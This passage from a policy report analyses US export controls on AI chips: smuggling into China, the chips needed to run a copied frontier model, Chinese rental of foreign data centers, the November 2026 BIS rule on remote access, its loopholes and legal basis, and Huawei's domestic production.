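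Singapore offered to help American officials inspect local companies, and the two governments agreed to work out arrangements for trusted users. Reliable inspections might prevent more diversion than a license would, because they would continue after the chips arrived. Inspectors would still have to catch people who swap labels, and the location checks that Congress was considering could help them.

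### Fewer chips, later and at a higher price

Even poorly enforced controls seem to have limited how many chips China has. If smugglers brought in 140,000 in 2024, that was still far fewer than the several million American companies bought, and each further shipment cost the smugglers money and put them at risk of prison.

Prices support this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that traders in China were selling servers with Nvidia's B200 chips for about 50 percent more than they cost in the United States. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could get all the chips they wanted through ordinary channels. At that price, the same budget buys about a third fewer chips, without warranties or Nvidia's support. Prices had also fallen since the servers first appeared in May, so the smugglers were evidently finding supplies.

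Delay is harder to measure, because different buyers got different chips at different times. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, and licensed deliveries to China began roughly two years later, around the middle of 2026. Smugglers delivered some of the same chips much sooner. For a developer that needed a few hundred chips, the controls may have caused months of delay and raised the price. A developer that needed 100,000 in a single data center had a far more serious problem, because a purchase of that size is hard to hide.

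The US government's own licensing may have mattered more than smuggling. In six months, BIS approved over six times as many chips for China as the median estimate of the number smuggled in during all of 2024. If Beijing had accepted them, the controls would have done much less to limit how many chips China obtained, even without smuggling.

China's own chip production is the main long-term threat to the controls. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports an estimate from July 2025 that SMIC would make about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips that year, while American companies planned to install over 14 million AI processors. Both numbers are old, and the second probably includes many less powerful chips. The Huawei estimate is also based on the assumption that production would stay at the previous year's level.

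Some of Huawei's early supply came from abroad. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that Huawei's claimed progress relied on parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers through shell companies. He predicted in a letter that Huawei's next chip would be worse because it would be made entirely in Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Earlier that year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies had estimated that TSMC unknowingly made more than two million of the main components for Huawei. India's PARAM machines had also relied on foreign processors, though India bought those legally.

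Lifting the controls would probably have slowed China's effort to build its own chip industry less than Huang hoped. He argued for years that refusing to sell in China would give the market to Chinese competitors and fund their research. His argument has some force, since a developer that can't buy Nvidia chips has to get Huawei's chips to work. But in 2026 China could have had hundreds of thousands of H200s and mostly declined them, so Beijing evidently means to build its own industry whether or not Nvidia may sell there.

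In July 2025, Moolenaar had proposed a compromise that would keep the limit slightly above the best chip China could make in large numbers, instead of at a fixed level of performance. This resembles the lower bound that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed for supercomputers, and it would avoid giving up sales to deny China something it already had. BIS would need accurate information about Chinese factories to apply it, and the competing claims about Huawei show how difficult that is to get.

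The cost to American companies depends on whether they have other customers. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November 2026 rules could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because demand for the newest chips exceeded supply. Both could be right. If Malaysia's order for 10,000 chips falls through while an American company is waiting for 10,000, Nvidia can sell the chips to the American company instead. Nvidia would lose revenue if supply caught up with demand.

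Southeast Asian companies, most of which had never been accused of diverting anything, can't replace a refused order so easily. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that he expected new projects to be delayed by months, and that lenders would not commit money to a data center whose chips might never come. Telephone companies, research institutes and government projects that want to own their chips would suffer more than those that rent from an American provider. In Malaysia, shares of two data center builders fell nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, and one analyst said an earlier American rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months.

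## Running a copied model: chips and rented computing

Someone who obtains a model's weights, by theft or from a public release, still needs computers to run them. Chip controls can therefore limit what an excluded country does with a model even after it has a copy. They limit large-scale uses most, because offering a model to millions of people or training its successor takes far more chips than running it for a few tasks.

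### How many chips a copy needs

The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, take up 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so chip controls can't stop anyone from keeping a copy.

To run the model quickly, a user has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 H100s at 4 bits per parameter, 35 at 8 bits and 70 at 16 bits. A thief who took a 16-bit copy could compress it to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

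The chips' memory must also hold data that the model stores about the text it has read and written so far, which grows with the length of the task. This estimate assumes 10 gigabytes of such data for each agent, meaning a session in which the model works through a long task by itself. Servers commonly hold eight H100s, so three servers have 24 chips and 1,920 gigabytes of memory. After the weights and about 120 gigabytes for other software, 400 gigabytes remain, enough for 40 agents at once.

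The agents' speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. Before each agent can write its next token, the chips may have to read all the weights and notes, which total 1.8 terabytes. 24 H100s can read about 80 terabytes a second, which allows about 44 tokens a second for each agent. If delays between chips halve that, each agent writes about 22 tokens a second, or roughly 1,000 words a minute. These are rough calculations, not measurements of Kimi K3, and a real system could easily run at half or twice this speed.

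| Use of the copied model | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Keeping the file | None |
| 40 agents on long tasks | 24 |
| 1,000 agents | 600 |
| 10,000 agents | 6,000 |
| A chatbot with 10 million daily users | About 4,700 |
| Training a new model with 10^26 operations in a little over three months | 30,000 |

The chatbot figure assumes that each user receives 5,000 tokens a day and that traffic at busy hours is three times the average. It also assumes shorter conversations, so that each group of 24 chips can handle 400 at once.

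At about $30,000 each, 24 chips cost $720,000, which a university or a successful criminal group could afford. An ordinary server with two terabytes of memory could run the model without AI chips, though slowly and for very few tasks at a time. Country tiers are unlikely to prevent use on this scale, since smugglers have already brought far larger numbers of chips into China. A few agents may be enough to do harm, because the attempted break-ins in the Vals tests cost so little.

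Chip tiers are more likely to limit uses that need thousands of chips for months. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3, and in October it apologized for limiting use of the updated model, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot owned the weights but couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. American companies have also run short of chips after popular releases, so export controls may explain only part of Moonshot's shortage.

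As models get smaller, chip tiers can restrain fewer of their uses. If developers halved the number of parameters needed for the same ability every year, a model as good as this one would have about 88 billion parameters in five years. At 4 bits each, they would take up 44 gigabytes and fit on one H100. A use that the tiers now control can therefore become uncontrollable even if no one smuggles another chip. Chip tiers would still limit an excluded country's use of the newest and largest models, and the number of agents it could run.

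### Renting chips in a third country

An excluded company can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. A Chinese developer can rent part of a Malaysian data center, train a model there and download the weights, while the chips stay with the owner, who bought them legally. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing treated this kind of rental as a service outside the export rules.

In May 2026, BIS reminded companies that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). The guidance was about buying chips, so a Chinese company could still rent them from someone else.

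Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers grew after April 2025, when the United States tightened its limits on a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, says Alibaba and ByteDance leased computing in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators. The Independent Singapore's *China’s AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that companies trained models on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly ran the finished models on Chinese chips at home. DeepSeek relied less on foreign data centers because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions.

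Some of these deals are very large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Measured by TPP, the chips equal about 34,000 H100s, slightly more than the table lists for training a model with 10^26 operations. Japan was in the most favored group under the January 2025 rule, so a tier based only on a data center's location would not have stopped Tencent.

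Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that it was between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as the number of H100 chips needed to supply it. The upper figure is all the computing commercially available to rent worldwide, minus what American labs use. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. If so, China was renting about as much computing power as smugglers had brought into the country through 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the smuggled chips.

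King calculates that even the lower figure would increase the computing available to China by more than 60 percent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rental to provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Adding 60 percent to what China owns would make the rented part about 38 percent of the total, which is roughly compatible with the institute's forecast given that researchers disagree about how much China owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by working backward from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, a method its author concedes involves a lot of guessing.

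The United States may have had reasons to tolerate rental. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that rental let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American suppliers and gave Washington a threat it could use later. A rented chip is also easier to withdraw than a smuggled one. But these benefits depend on someone checking what the customers do, and King was not aware of any provider that told the government how much it rented to China.

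### The control of November 2026

The BIS rule of November 19, 2026, which also introduced licenses for five countries, is meant to close this gap. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including their subsidiaries elsewhere.

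An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. TPP multiplies those two figures, so the limit in H100s is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for newer chips. A data center would exceed the limit with 334 B200s or four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, which is 45 times the limit.

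The limit restricts training much more than running a copy. At the useful computing rate assumed earlier for a leading 2024 chip, 757 H100s would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about seven months to match the computing used to train Kimi K2.5. But they could run more than 1,200 agents on the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and more each year if models of the same ability keep shrinking. American officials had to keep raising the old supercomputer limits as faster machines became common. To hold back the same uses of AI, they might have to lower this limit, even as faster chips make it more of a burden on ordinary businesses.

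A data center operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", separate sites that share work and data as one system, even if only a digital network connects them. An operator that rented a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 300 in Jakarta through one such system would exceed the limit. The rule also refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that ten Chinese customers renting 100 chips each would together exceed the limit.

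The requirement can apply long after delivery. If an operator in Osaka bought 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later wanted to rent 1,000 to a Chinese developer, it would need BIS's permission first. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centers run by American companies abroad get no exemption.

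Chip suppliers have to find out about their customers' customers. Before selling chips to a foreign data center, an exporter should learn how the data center checks its customers and whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the checks have to go further if a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

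The rule gives operators that already rent large amounts of computing to excluded companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face "future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't explained what it will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies but has no license by the deadline. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved computing for five to seven years, so BIS's decision could force operators to choose between breaking a contract and losing access to new chips.

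BIS made an exception for chips used only to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or advertisements that a user sees. Suppliers must report these arrangements to BIS. The exception spares shops and social networks whose use of AI has little military value, and it excludes any system that generates text, images or software. But the same chips can also run a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Katten also found that the rule contradicts itself, because its introduction says that operators serving recommender systems need a license after 90 days.

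### Ways around the limit

An excluded company could rent from several unrelated providers. If ten providers each rented it 700 H100s, none would exceed the limit, but the company would have 7,000 chips, enough for more than 11,000 agents. Agents working on separate tasks hardly need to communicate, so they could easily run on ten sites. The sites might count as linked if the company used its own software to manage the work across them, but each provider might know only about its own 700 chips.

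Training is harder to split, because thousands of chips have to exchange large amounts of data while they adjust the same weights. Slow connections between cities would leave many of the chips waiting. Developers can use methods that exchange data less often, but they usually lose some efficiency. Dividing an order among providers therefore works well for running a copied model but poorly for training a much better one.

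A company could instead hide its ownership. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese developers were already exploring access to data centers in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times. The insiders thought these arrangements would be risky and that enough chips would be hard to find in one place. A front company also attracts more attention the more chips it requests. BIS's presumption of knowledge helps against an operator that refuses to answer questions, but not against one whose customer has given complete but false answers.

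Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the requirement. American authorities could inspect the building, though. The Chinese developers' interest in local front companies may be a precaution against the providers' policies or a later law.

Nvidia tried a weaker limit of its own in early November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says the company told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. An operator with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies and still complied. Under BIS's rule, the same operator would need a license for its next delivery once it rented 758 H100s to Chinese companies.

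Enforcement abroad depends mostly on the operators' need for more chips. BIS can refuse to license the next delivery, but it can't easily make a Malaysian company disconnect a customer from chips the company already has. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. These disclosures could help inspectors find operators with more chips than their declared customers need.

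Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Trade relations may affect how strictly the United States applies the rule. On the day BIS released it, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Case-by-case review allows similar decisions about licenses.

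Within days of the rule, bankers began reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to end remote access for most Chinese labs. But some Chinese companies had anticipated it, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that several were trying to reserve chips abroad before the restrictions arrived. The 90-day period still applies to those deals if they are large enough, so early buyers may have gained only a few months.

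### Whether BIS has the authority

The rule's legal basis is strongest when someone ships a chip across a border. BIS has long required licenses for exports based on what the buyer will do with them, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one such use. Renting already installed chips to a new customer is harder to describe as an export or transfer, because the chips stay where they are and their owner may not change. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't clearly identify which prohibition existing operators would violate by continuing to serve Chinese customers without a license after the 90 days.

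In October 2023, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this requirement always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them or rented more than half of a data center's computing power, and it invites companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "has never been limited" to companies receiving the chips. If that reading is correct, some of the large rentals of 2024 and 2025 were illegal, although everyone involved thought they were lawful at the time.

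Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about earlier deals open to challenge. National Law Review suggests that BIS is presenting a new interpretation as one that had applied for years. BIS's reading of "for an entity" is reasonable, particularly when an operator buys chips to fill one Chinese customer's order. But an operator that relied on BIS's older opinions on cloud computing would have a good defense.

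The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by giving BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. Because the bill regulates access rather than shipments, it could also cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced it, told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access. BIS's support for the bill also weakens its claim that the 2023 control already covered large rentals.

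If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again. Until a law passes or a court rules, an operator has to weigh the chance of winning a lawsuit against the chance that BIS will refuse its next order of chips. Most will probably comply, since a data center that can't buy new chips quickly loses customers. The legal doubt matters more for an operator that doesn't expect to get more American chips anyway.

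### Chinese-made chips

None of these controls reach a model running on Chinese chips in China. The companies that trained models in Southeast Asia were already moving much of the everyday use of those models to domestic chips, because it is easier to switch to a new kind of chip for running a finished model than for training one. A country that obtained a copy of an American model could do the same once its engineers had adapted the software.

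Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If each did half the work of an H100, together they could run more than 600,000 agents on the copied model. China's government could easily reserve a few thousand of the chips for its military or intelligence services. Chip tiers therefore can't keep a copied model from a government with its own chip industry, although they might make it choose between running the model on a huge scale and using the chips for something else.

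That choice is already difficult for Chinese companies. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free more computing for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that chip shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one, and controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips Chinese factories can produce.

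DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds with little Nvidia hardware, chip tiers will have lost some of their power over training too. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks the rental rule could push Chinese companies to work harder on domestic chips but doesn't expect quick results. Meanwhile, DeepSeek can't run its existing models on the Huawei chips it is using to train V5.
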